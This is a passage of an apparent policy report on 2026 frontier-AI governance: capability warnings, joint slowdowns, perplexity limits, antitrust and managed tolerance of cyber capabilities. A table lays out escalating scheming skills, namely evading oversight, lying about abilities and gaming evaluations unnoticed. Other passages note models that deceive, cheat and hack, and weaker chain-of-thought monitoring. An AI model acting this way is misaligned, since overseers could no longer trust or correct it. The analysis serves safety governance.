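A rival also learns from a warning what is possible and who is ahead. A government that learns a goal can be reached will spend more confidently on it, and a company that learns it is behind may cut corners to catch up. The Frontier Model Forum adds that companies stop sharing safety information if they fear doing so will bring regulatory penalties, legal liability or a competitive disadvantage.

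This objection was weak in the best-known cases of 2026, because the companies soon made the information public. OpenAI concluded that Astra might have reached its Critical level and announced this the next day. Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview six weeks before the company publicly described what the model could do. A confidential warning during that period would have given an ally up to six weeks to prepare. Even if the warning had leaked, rivals would have learned the main fact only slightly sooner.

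The objection is stronger when a company plans to keep a model for its own use, since the warning might then be the only way a rival could find out about it. A warning that covers only what a model can do reveals much less than one that includes the methods behind the model or the details of a test. In biology, for example, a detailed account of a successful test could itself help someone make a weapon.

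### Warning in stages

Pistillo and Stix want warnings to go out well before a model becomes dangerous. They break a dangerous capability down into precursory capabilities, which are simpler skills that a model must have first. Emptying a vault, for example, requires picking locks, which requires handling the tools. They arrange these skills in zones leading up to a red line, the level of risk that is unacceptable without adequate safeguards. Their worked example is scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals that its developers did not intend.

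| Distance from the red line | What the model can do, for example |
|---|---|
| Furthest | Reason that some form of oversight might apply to it |
| Closer | Reason about pursuing its goals covertly |
| Closer still | Reason that it needs to evade or disable oversight |
| Near | Achieve goals covertly and lie about its abilities |
| Very near | Do the same under strong oversight |
| At the line | Game its evaluations without anyone noticing |

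A developer would tell its national institute as soon as it found one of these skills in its own tests. The institute would then alert its counterparts abroad, provided they could keep the information safe. As a model approached the red line, the institutes would guard the information more closely and, if necessary, classify it.

Some evidence from Mythos Preview supports this approach. Its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, had shown a weak form of the same ability in the Firefox tests. But Anthropic was still assessing Opus 4.6 in early February, and staff were using Mythos Preview by the end of that month, so even a prompt alert might have given other countries only a few more weeks of warning.

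Another problem is that the lower zones would set off too many alarms. An alarm for better coding, one of the general skills behind Mythos Preview's hacking, would sound for every new model. Most current models can probably also reason about whether someone is overseeing them. The institutes would have to ignore many of the early signals or find more specific ones.

Pistillo and Stix argue that sharing information with an institute need not help rivals, because an institute does not compete with AI companies and can keep their secrets. Governments also exchange sensitive information every day about nuclear safety, disease and crime. The EU has agreements with both Britain and the United States on protecting classified material. Intelligence agencies write "tearlines", short versions of a secret report that give a partner enough to act on without revealing sources or methods. An institute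 could similarly report that a model has reached a certain zone without naming the model or revealing the test.

This scheme is a good answer for rival companies and close allies, but it works less well between rival states. The British institute can be neutral between OpenAI and Google, but China would not regard it as neutral between itself and the United States. Under the scheme, the EU could have learned about Mythos Preview sooner, but China would probably have learned about it from the news.

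### A clearinghouse for dangerous capabilities

A different design, also from 2024, borrows from the way security researchers report software flaws privately so that the makers can fix them before attackers find out. Developers, outside testers and independent researchers would report dangerous capabilities to a coordinator, preferably inside the US government. The coordinator would sort the reports and pass the serious ones to whoever could defend against them, such as the cybersecurity agency CISA for hacking capabilities or companies that make synthetic DNA for biological ones.

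In its worked example, which resembles what happened in 2026, a developer finds partway through training that its model can attack critical infrastructure without human help. The developer tells the coordinator and tightens security around the model, while CISA checks the result and alerts the White House. Agencies then use the model to find flaws and get them fixed. When an adversary builds a similar model a year later, its attacks achieve little.

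The design addresses the leak objection. It aims to give defenders as much time as possible, so it tries to ensure that attackers either don't know about the capability or can't get a model that has it. Reports go only to those who need them. The coordinator would also need strong security, because a single office with a list of every new dangerous capability would be a valuable target for spies.

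Because of this secrecy, other countries find out late or not at all. The American government would decide case by case whether to tell its closest intelligence partners, particular countries or an existing non-proliferation group. Other countries would benefit mainly from repairs to software that they also use. The good outcome also assumes that a year is long enough to make the repairs. About seven months after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic still knew of patches for only a small share of the open-source flaws it had counted.

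### Reciprocal warning backed by chip records

The two designs from 2024 would work best among allies. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) considers a warning system for rivals. To avoid surprising each other, the United States and China would each declare in advance any training run that used more than a set amount of computing power. Neither would have to stop or limit its training.

So that the declarations could be checked, laboratories, cloud companies and operators of large computing clusters would have to keep tamper-evident records of how they used their chips. A body run jointly by the two countries would compare the records with chip inventories and other evidence, and could ask to visit a site if it found a discrepancy. It would have to work fast, because discovering an undeclared run after the model had been trained and copied would give the other country useful information but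 no warning.

A declaration reports only that a large training run is coming, so it reveals less about a model than a test result does but is a cruder warning. The recipient would not know whether the model could hack or help design a pathogen. Declarations could also miss dangerous abilities that a company adds without a large run, by training more efficiently or letting an existing model reason for longer.

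The declaration reveals little about how a model works, but Daley points out that the records behind it might show how quickly a country can bring chips together, where its bottlenecks are, which sites do military work and how often a laboratory runs experiments. The risk grows as analysis improves, because a rival could store the records and learn more from them later with better AI. Each side would then want to share less, which would make the other less certain that it was seeing everything. The other would demand more access, and that would revive the fear of spying.

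As a partial remedy, Daley proposes building the system to extract only the fact in question, such as whether a run exceeded the limit, and to let the inspected country check what the inspectors collected and kept. Researchers have shown how to measure and reduce leaks in six narrow tasks of this kind, but nobody has shown that the approach would work across a whole country's data centres against a determined intelligence service.

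Even a system that leaked nothing else would reveal who was preparing the biggest training runs, so the leading government has to want the bargain too. Daley thinks it might want it if it expected a small lead to be temporary and feared that a surprise would force it into an expensive emergency effort. If it believed that a large enough lead would be decisive and permanent, it would have good reason to keep quiet, even if its rival wanted a warning.

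The American government's behaviour doesn't fully fit either case. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told The Straits Times that Trump's confidence in an American lead made it easier for him to approve talks with China. The same confidence could make him reluctant to share anything that helped China catch up. Bessent said after the Shenzhen meeting that the United States would restrict sales of advanced chips to China. Chan thought an AI arms-control treaty was very unlikely in the foreseeable future. Reciprocal warning would require less than such a treaty, but Washington would still have to tell Beijing about the largest American training runs while trying to deny China the chips for its own.

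## Proposals for a joint slowdown

A warning gives other countries time to prepare for a dangerous model, but the model's developer can carry on as before. Starting in June 2026, leaders and employees of the biggest AI companies called for pacing, which means deliberately slowing frontier AI development. OpenAI and Anthropic each paced their own development for some weeks that year, but most of the proposals were for several developers to slow down together.

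### Why companies that favour a slowdown keep going

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* compares the companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does what is best for itself and both end up worse off. In an invented example, two developers, A and B, each start with 8 points. A developer that continues at full speed gains 5 points in customers, investment and staff, but it also makes a disaster more likely, which takes 4 points from each developer.

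| | B slows down | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A slows down | A gets 8, B gets 8 | A gets 4, B gets 9 |
| A continues | A gets 9, B gets 4 | A gets 5, B gets 5 |

If B slows down, A gets 9 by continuing and 8 by slowing down. If B continues, A gets 5 by continuing and 4 by slowing down. A does better by continuing whatever B does, and the same is true of B. So both continue and get 5 each, although each would get 8 if both slowed down.

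A mere promise to slow down doesn't help, because each developer still gains a point by breaking it. An enforceable agreement adds a penalty. Suppose a developer that continues loses *F* points if inspectors catch it, which happens with probability *d*. The average penalty for continuing is then *dF*, and slowing down becomes the better choice once *dF* is greater than 1. If inspectors catch every violation, a penalty of just over 1 point is enough. If they catch one violation in ten, the penalty has to exceed 10 points. Neither developer can have that many points in this example, so heavy penalties can't fully make up for weak inspection.

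The dilemma also depends on how dangerous the developers think continuing is. If continuing took 6 points from each developer instead of 4, both would do better to slow down even without an agreement. A company that keeps going must therefore believe that the benefit of speed outweighs the added danger, perhaps because it expects a rival to create the same danger anyway.

Rodriguez (2026) points out in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* that each week a company holds back gives its rivals time to release a better model and win over customers, investors and researchers. Companies also can't see what their rivals are doing. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, complained that they increasingly had to make important safety decisions without knowing whether other developers had comparable standards.

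### The option to pause

On 4 June, Anthropic's research arm, the Anthropic Institute, published *When AI Builds Itself*, by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark and the institute's leader, Marina Favaro. They were worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and train their own successors without people directing each step. By then Claude was writing more than 80% of Anthropic's internal code, according to Axios. Clark and Favaro said that full self-improvement had not arrived but "could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for" (Fortune, 2026).

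Anthropic wanted the world to have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" frontier development so that safety research and society could catch up, according to The Online Citizen's *Anthropic urges global AI pause as self-improving systems edge closer* (2026). It did not ask anyone to stop immediately. It supported a pause only if several well-resourced developers at or near the frontier, in several countries, agreed to stop under the same conditions. This was consistent with its new policy, since in February it had withdrawn its promise to pause alone.

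Clark and Favaro also wanted ways to verify a pause. Verification is difficult because, as EM360Tech notes, companies can train a frontier model in the same data centres and on the same chips they use for ordinary AI work. Photographs from above can show a missile silo but not what the chips in a data centre are computing. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the institute planned to help build the systems a credible pause would need and to discuss verification with policymakers and researchers.

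### Pacing the Frontier

Employees of rival companies took up the idea on 28 July in an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatories on the first day, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), and Willison later counted 1,324. The signatories included Amodei of Anthropic and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, organised the letter, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it as companies after publication, Notebookcheck reported.

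The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. They did not ask any company to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan that they did not want a pause but wanted the option of one later, with a third party's support (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

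The letter's request was modest, which helps explain why so many rivals signed it. It was still useful because inspection methods take time to develop, and a government that waits for an emergency to start work on them will not have them ready. But the letter did not specify what would trigger a slowdown, how long it would last or who could order it.

Some employees were more alarmed than the letter's wording suggests. Leo Gao of OpenAI, who signed it, compared the expected acceleration to a "runaway nuclear chain reaction", according to Axios. Two researchers, Joe Benton and Jacob Coxon, left Anthropic in late August and early September. Coxon warned that companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence", and Benton thought they were investing too little in safety (Singh, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development*). On 24 November, Axios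 reported that some staff feared that certain unreleased models were unsafe to release.

Outsiders cannot check such fears without access to the models, but the companies' own decisions make the fears more credible. OpenAI had already withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, and Anthropic announced its pause on general releases six days after the Axios report.

### The lawmakers' framework

On 3 September, five state legislators who had sponsored the frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois called on developers to agree on a slowdown. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026) asked for a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" that the companies would negotiate together and third parties could verify. The legislators still wanted government action, but they expected AI to advance faster than governments could respond. They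 thought coordinated pacing was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe.

The statement calls for inspection but does not mention penalties. A company that broke the agreement would be embarrassed and might lose staff, but that may not deter it if it could gain a commercial lead. Companies could give the agreement some legal force by writing it into their safety frameworks, which California can enforce. However, the fines are small for companies this size, and a company could change its framework before breaking the agreement.

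### Amodei's two routes

Nine days later, Amodei (2026) made his own case for pacing in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He argues that a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because models then were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. Current models can deceive, cheat and hack, so researchers can now study these problems directly. Amodei believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if companies used the time to make models safer.

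Altman, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the idea of a joint slowdown. According to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, President Trump did not support it, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". The White House accord later that month did not provide for a slowdown.

In a second essay on 30 November, Amodei wrote that stopping AI development altogether was neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build the most powerful AI first. But the essay called for a federal law with much stronger powers than Amodei had wanted in June. *Policy on the AI Exponential* had proposed in June that the government be able to block the release of a dangerous model, as it can ground an unsafe aircraft, and had left tougher measures for later. By November, Amodei also wanted officials to be able to block training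 and internal use.

The November essay considers two ways to slow frontier AI development. A government could cap the computing power companies use, or it could forbid them to train or deploy models beyond certain capability thresholds until their safety measures had caught up. Amodei prefers the thresholds and would have a qualified agency such as CAISI set them, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, but he does not propose specific values for them.

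Computing power is easier to count because it depends on physical chips, but it is becoming a less reliable indicator of how dangerous a model is. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in December that the company had trained most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in California's law, and that some of these models had advanced the frontier. A cap based on old assumptions about efficiency could miss such models, while a much lower cap would also cover harmless models.

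Capability thresholds address the danger more directly but are harder to apply before training, when there is no model to test. An agency would have to predict a model's abilities from its predecessor or early checkpoints, and abilities sometimes appear unexpectedly. The agency would also need far more resources for testing than CAISI has now.

Amodei also proposes a legal speed limit on self-improvement. A company that trained a significantly more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the next generation, and the agency could extend the wait, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). During that time, people could study the new model and use it for safety work. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment.

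Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He imagines that there might be six more generations of Claude once self-improvement takes off. Six waits of 60 to 90 days, as under the proposed law, would add 12 to 18 months, roughly the extra time Amodei hopes for. Six waits of 14 days, as under Anthropic's voluntary version, would add at most 12 weeks, far short of that.

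### Perplexity as a common measure

Companies that agree on a limit also need a way to tell when one of them has reached it. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model reads a passage and, before each token, assigns a probability to every token that might come next. If *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on are the probabilities it gave to the *n* tokens that actually came next, then:

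perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*)

Suppose the model gave the correct tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The product is 1/64, and the cube root of 64 is 4, so the perplexity is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity is better, and a model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would score 1.

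OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, the post in which Pachocki made the proposal, gives the logarithm of this number for several of the company's models. OpenAI measured it on some of its own code kept out of the training data. The second column below converts the results to ordinary perplexity, assuming the usual natural logarithm.

| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | What Pachocki associates with it |
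|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 2.7 | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 2.5 | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| 0.76 | 2.1 | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | Further major abilities, not yet known |

Pachocki argues that tests of particular skills soon become too easy, while better prediction keeps producing new and often surprising abilities. He wants developers to agree on a first limit and not to cross it until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. One possible condition for crossing it is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, which worked less well on Astra than on earlier models. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reported that he did not propose a value for the limit or a date.

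On 30 November, a few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and Brockman endorsed limits of this kind. They proposed limits, which would change over time, on how much smarter than people AI may become, arguing that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if they could not understand it. Developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before crossing each threshold, and the first conditions would focus on whether people can monitor the models. Altman and Brockman would use perplexity alongside other tests.

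Pachocki acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare across companies. One reason is that companies divide text into tokens differently. If another company split the example passage into six tokens instead of three, and its model still gave the whole passage a probability of 1/64, the perplexity would be 2 instead of 4, even though the model predicted the passage no better. Companies could avoid this by measuring perplexity per character, but they would still have to agree on a text that none of them had used in training. Small errors matter because perplexity falls only from about 2.7 for GPT-3.5 to about 2.1 for OpenAI's best mathematical models.

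Perplexity also misses abilities that a model gains after pretraining. Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. In that time, OpenAI made its models much more capable by training them to reason. A perplexity limit set just below GPT-4's score would have missed most of that progress.

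Kaplan made a similar objection on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game, and that a limit based on it would push developers towards more reinforcement learning. A company could stop pretraining just before reaching the limit and make the model more capable by other means. That might even make the model more dangerous, because reinforcement learning can encourage the kind of persistence that led to the Hugging Face break-in.

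These criticisms are reasons not to use perplexity as the only limit, but OpenAI did not propose that. Perplexity could still serve as an alarm that prompts closer testing, because a sudden improvement would suggest that new abilities were coming. Kaplan published Anthropic's figures and offered to work with OpenAI on measurement, so both companies have now revealed information they would normally hide from each other.

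### Would a slowdown help the leaders?

Critics have questioned the companies' motives. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) points out that Anthropic reportedly filed confidentially to go public only days before its June paper. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf accepts that competition encourages recklessness but notes that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. If every company slows down by the same amount, the leader stays ahead. Karpf therefore objects to letting the industry regulate itself.

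A company that expects others to refuse a joint slowdown can also call for one without giving anything up. Its efforts to make an agreement possible are better evidence of its sincerity. Anthropic has given access to outside evaluators, who could check whether it was keeping its side of a deal, and Amodei wants officials to have the power to stop its training runs. OpenAI has published figures that help its competitors. These are real steps, but a long pause would require the companies to give up much more.

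Häggström thinks companies that fear their own models should stop work on them. He compares these companies to a driver in thick fog who knows the Grand Canyon is near and proposes only to slow down. The companies reply that a less careful rival would carry on, but that is a weak excuse for refusing to pause for a few weeks, which OpenAI and Anthropic have both shown they can do.

An agreement among today's leading AI companies would also leave out newer ones. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Top Scientist Urges ‘Extreme Caution’ With Pace of AI* (2026) reported that Recursive Superintelligence, a start-up pursuing self-improving AI, had raised $650 million. Such a company could overtake the others during a slowdown if it found a cheaper method. A law could cover it even if it chose not to join a private agreement.

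### Antitrust law

Antitrust law restricts agreements among competitors because such agreements can keep prices high or products off the market. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to delay their next models, customers would wait longer for better products, and a court might not accept safety as a justification. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court refused to let engineers justify a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous structures.

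Amodei acknowledged in September that some useful forms of coordination would be "legally challenging" and need government support. Sharing safety research or agreeing on how to measure perplexity carries much less legal risk for companies than agreeing on release dates. For a slowdown, Congress could grant an antitrust exemption or impose the limits itself. If the limits were law, companies would be obeying it rather than making a deal with one another, and the government could punish violations. The state legislators' framework carries more legal risk because it asks the companies to negotiate the pace directly.

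### The China objection

The most common argument against an American slowdown is that China would catch up. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that Amodei estimates American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of China. He would protect this lead by restricting chip exports and strengthening defences against theft while seeking an agreement with Beijing. Mowshowitz agrees that the United States has a large enough lead to take reasonable precautions. Some experts told Nolan that the answer was an agreement with mutual limits and verification, like those on nuclear weapons.

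Chinese commentators were hostile to Amodei's September proposal. Alberto recounts that the state-run Global Times called it an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance. That suspicion is easy to understand because Amodei proposed combining cooperation with export controls, so China would be agreeing to slow down while the United States tried to keep it behind.

The size of the lead limits how much time an American slowdown can gain. Suppose American companies are nine months ahead and work at half speed while Chinese companies continue as before. China would catch up after 18 months, by which time the Americans would have made nine months of progress and gained nine months for safety work. A gentler slowdown would take longer to use up the lead but would gain no more time. On Amodei's estimate, the United States could gain 6 to 12 months without falling behind, somewhat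 less than the year or two he wants. To gain more, it would have to persuade China to slow down too or find a way to hold it back. However, Chinese developers learn partly from American models, so an American slowdown might slow them a little.

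## Tolerating a capability while defences catch up

Managed tolerance relies on the time just after a dangerous capability appears, when only a few organisations have it. Its supporters argue that the capability will spread whatever governments do, so defenders should use this time to make it less harmful. A joint slowdown, by contrast, would give the world more time before the capability appears.

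### Why scarcity does not last

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner argues that governments probably don't have to keep dangerous AI models out of the wrong hands indefinitely. Toner agrees that better AI could make it much easier to hack power grids or release engineered diseases, that some people will try, and that a single success could be catastrophic. Many people conclude from these risks that governments must restrict access indefinitely. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, for example, had proposed tracking advanced chips, locking down model weights and building safeguards into models.

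Toner's objection rests on two opposing cost trends. Training the best model in the world gets more expensive every year, but matching a fixed level of ability gets much cheaper once somebody has reached it. A government can track the frontier by watching the few companies with enormous computing clusters, but it can't keep a fixed ability scarce that way, because more people can afford it each year. A task that needed a world-class cluster can often run on a laptop's gaming chip only a couple of years later.

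To show where this leads, Toner imagines that the uranium needed for a small nuclear weapon kept shrinking. At first, inspectors would have to watch only large stocks and enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to watch anyone with a big enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The controls would become more invasive and less effective.

Early language models followed this pattern. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) reports that OpenAI spent at least $4.6 million on computing to train GPT-3 in 2020, and that two years later another company offered to match it for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained models using more computing power than GPT-3 had required.

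This argument is strong against permanent scarcity but weak against delay, which Toner supports. The adaptation buffer is the time between the first model with a capability and the point when that capability is cheap and widely available. Toner would lengthen it by keeping new models private for a while, and by forecasting dangerous abilities earlier so that defenders can start sooner. When Toner presses people who call for nonproliferation, many turn out to want little more than a delay of a year or two.

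### What a 13-fold fall does to a price

In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) of Epoch AI found that the lowest price of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games fell about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a task that costs $1 million today would cost $1,000,000 ÷ 13ᵗ after *t* years. *The Price of Progress* (2025) gives a lower estimate of a 5- to 10-fold fall each year.

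| Yearly fall in price | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| 5-fold | $200,000 | $40,000 |
| 10-fold | $100,000 | $10,000 |
| 13-fold | $77,000 | $5,900 |
| 75-fold at first, slowing to 4.7-fold | About $30,000 | $3,000 to $4,000 |

The last row is a rough calculation based on another of Roodman and Bye's findings, that prices fall fastest just after a level of performance first appears. This puts defenders at a disadvantage, because most of the fall happens while they are still preparing.

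A cheap model is of little use to a criminal if its safeguards work, so the prices of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without safeguards, are more relevant. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) compared some open-weight models with older closed ones in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* On cyber tasks that both models always solved, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task. GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model released four months later, cost $6.12, close to the roughly $6.50 expected if prices fell 13-fold a year. The price fell much faster between Opus 4.5, which cost $12.50, and DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese model released five months later, which cost $0.28.

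AISI used advertised prices, and the comparison leaves out tasks that either model sometimes failed. A real attack also requires people, access to the target and a way to profit, and there is no reason to expect those costs to fall 13-fold a year.

### The buffer after Mythos Preview

OpenAI took somewhere between a few weeks and three months to catch up with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. UK AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in the same month that Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 passed 71.4% of expert-level tasks, against 68.6% for Mythos Preview. A newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview then pulled ahead again on AISI's simulated networks. By late June, US officials were restricting GPT-5.6, reportedly because its abilities were "Mythos-like".

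The buffer continued after that because OpenAI still controlled access to its models. It ends when anyone can run a comparable model without such controls. AISI found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well as closed models from four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

An open-weight model would match Mythos Preview between August and November 2026 if the shorter gap held, or between October 2026 and February 2027 if the longer one did. But AISI warned that its results do not predict whether open models will repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made. Epoch AI had estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in cyber skills. If open models stay four to seven months behind that trend, they would take 11 to 14 months to match Mythos Preview, until spring 2027.

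Moonshot announced Kimi K3, the first large open-weight model after GLM-5.2, on 16 July and published its weights eleven days later. The British and American institutes tested it together and published their findings in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a month after officials had told the American institute to stop releasing assessments. Kimi K3 was significantly below the newest frontier models but above GLM-5.2, according to Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions*. It is also hard to run, since Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised chips. That obstacle may not last long, because Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reported that the best open models able to run on a single consumer graphics chip were a year or less behind the frontier on general benchmarks.

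Uren (2026) argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that it was already too late to confine these abilities to well-meaning users. That claim was premature in June, when the best open model matched closed models from February or earlier, so defenders still had some months. But Anthropic's patch counts suggest that even the longest delay estimated here may be too short for volunteer maintainers.

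### What to do with the time

Bernardi and colleagues sort the possible defences by which step towards harm they interrupt: someone develops the capability, it spreads, someone uses it, the use succeeds, and damage follows. Most AI policy targets the first two steps. Adaptation means accepting that the capability will spread and intervening in the later steps.

| Aim | Against emails that trick staff into giving access | Against attacks on critical infrastructure |
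|---|---|---|
| Avoid: make harmful use harder or riskier | Hide staff names and contact details | Agree with other countries on bringing attackers to justice |
| Defend: keep the attempt from succeeding | Train staff and limit who can open sensitive files | Use AI in defence and share information about threats |
| Remedy: limit the damage afterwards | Keep false documents among the real ones | Have backup systems, repair plans and compensation |

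Toner suggests similar measures for cybersecurity, including a large programme to help operators of critical infrastructure change their practices, incentives to build the best models into defensive software before attackers get equivalents, and plans for recovering from a major attack.

After Mythos Preview, the main effort went into defence, that is, finding and patching flaws. On 14 July the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for flaws found with AI. Remedies deserve more attention than they have had. A hospital that can restore its records from a backup is better off whichever flaw the attacker used, and it can prepare without access to any advanced model. Such measures are worth having even if the buffer is shorter than expected.

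Toner thinks that always having newer models than attackers will help defenders in some cases, but treats it as only one part of the strategy. Some people hope it will be enough to keep defenders safe, but the slow patching after Mythos Preview supports Toner's view.

### Whom does withholding delay?

Keeping a model private also keeps it from most defenders. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models this trade-off mathematically. It assumes that a developer already has a dangerous model and can choose one of four policies: keep control of access, give chosen defenders a head start before publishing the weights, publish the weights at once with safeguards, or publish them with few restrictions.

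While the model is restricted, others look for a substitute by building, stealing or buying one, or by waiting for a rival to publish. The main variables are:

| Symbol | Meaning | Commey's illustrative value |
|---|---|---|
| λ_S | Rate at which well-resourced attackers obtain a substitute | 0.95 a year, an average wait of 1.05 years |
| λ_D | The same rate for ordinary defenders | 0.70 a year, an average wait of 1.43 years |
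| μ | Rate at which chosen defenders put protection in place | 2.5 a year, an average of about five months |
| τ | Length of the chosen defenders' head start | Up to two years |
| *m* | Continuing harm from casual attackers, who act only if access is easy | Highest when the weights are public |
| *b* | Continuing benefits of access, such as privacy and competition | Highest when the weights are public |
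| *I* | One-off loss because nobody can recall published weights | Zero under controlled access |

Welfare is calculated by adding up each year's benefits minus harms, with later years counting for less, and then subtracting the one-off loss. Harm grows more than proportionally as the gap widens between what attackers and defenders can do.

Commey's main result is that restriction gives well-resourced attackers an advantage in access exactly when λ_S is greater than λ_D. The chance of having a substitute after *t* years is 1 − e^(−λ*t*). With the values in the table, an attacker has a 61% chance of having one after a year, and a defender has 50%. Publishing the model on the first day would have raised both chances to 100%, which is a larger increase for the defender.

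Restriction may still be worthwhile, if only because casual attackers have almost no substitutes and publication gives them nearly the full ability. Publication can also add more capability for attackers than for defenders if defenders find substitutes faster. In one of Commey's examples, it adds 3.7 times as much for the attacker as for the defender.

The model also shows when a head start like Project Glasswing's is useful. Defenders have to put their protection in place before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. The chance of this is

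μ ÷ (μ + λ_S) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ_S)τ)).

Suppose attackers need six months on average to find a substitute, close to the lag that AISI measured, and the head start lasts a year. Defenders who need three months on average to make repairs would then finish in time in about two-thirds of cases. Those who need six months would do so in about half, and those who need a year in about a third. Extending the head start to two years would barely change these figures, because attackers usually have their substitute within the first year. Money for repairs would help more than longer exclusive access.

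With Commey's illustrative values, a head start of 1.72 years is the best option, slightly ahead of publishing immediately with safeguards. Commey then varied thirteen inputs across 2,048 combinations. Publishing with safeguards was best in 43.6% of them, the head start in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3% and publishing with few restrictions in 6.8%. These shares depend heavily on the ranges Commey chose and are not probabilities. Controlled access was best in 7.7% of cases with narrower ranges and 32.3% with wider ones.

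Some of the model's assumptions are doubtful. It treats each group's chance of finding a substitute as constant over time, but falling prices should raise it. It also treats the groups' searches as independent, but a single open-weight release can equip attackers and defenders on the same day. It further assumes that access is all or nothing and that the developer always keeps to its announced policy. Nobody has measured λ_S or λ_D. More fundamentally, the model begins after the dangerous capability exists, so it can't show whether the developer should have created it.

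The response to the Hugging Face break-in gives some evidence that restrictions hinder defenders. The company's staff wanted AI to help analyse more than 17,000 records of what the attacker had done, but commercial models refused because the records contained real attack code, so they ran GLM-5.2 on their own computers instead. ORF Middle East's *The Hugging Face Hack* objects more generally that American companies give their most capable cyber models to a few hundred approved organisations, although nobody drawing up such a list can know who will be attacked next. Commey suggests that important defenders could keep a vetted model of their own, or that developers could set up an emergency mode for responders whose identity they have checked. Both proposals are narrower than publishing everything.

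### The comparison with nuclear latency

Governments already tolerate one dangerous capability, nuclear latency, under certain conditions. A country has nuclear latency if it could build a bomb fairly quickly but has not done so. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept international inspections of their civilian nuclear plants. They may still enrich uranium for their reactors, although the same technology can make material for a bomb.

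Inspectors concentrate on the material because enrichment usually needs large plants or gives off detectable traces, as Allison and Herzog (2025) explain in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*. A country could assemble the weapon itself unnoticed in a small laboratory. So far, only nine countries have nuclear weapons. But the tolerance has limits, and Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in 2025.

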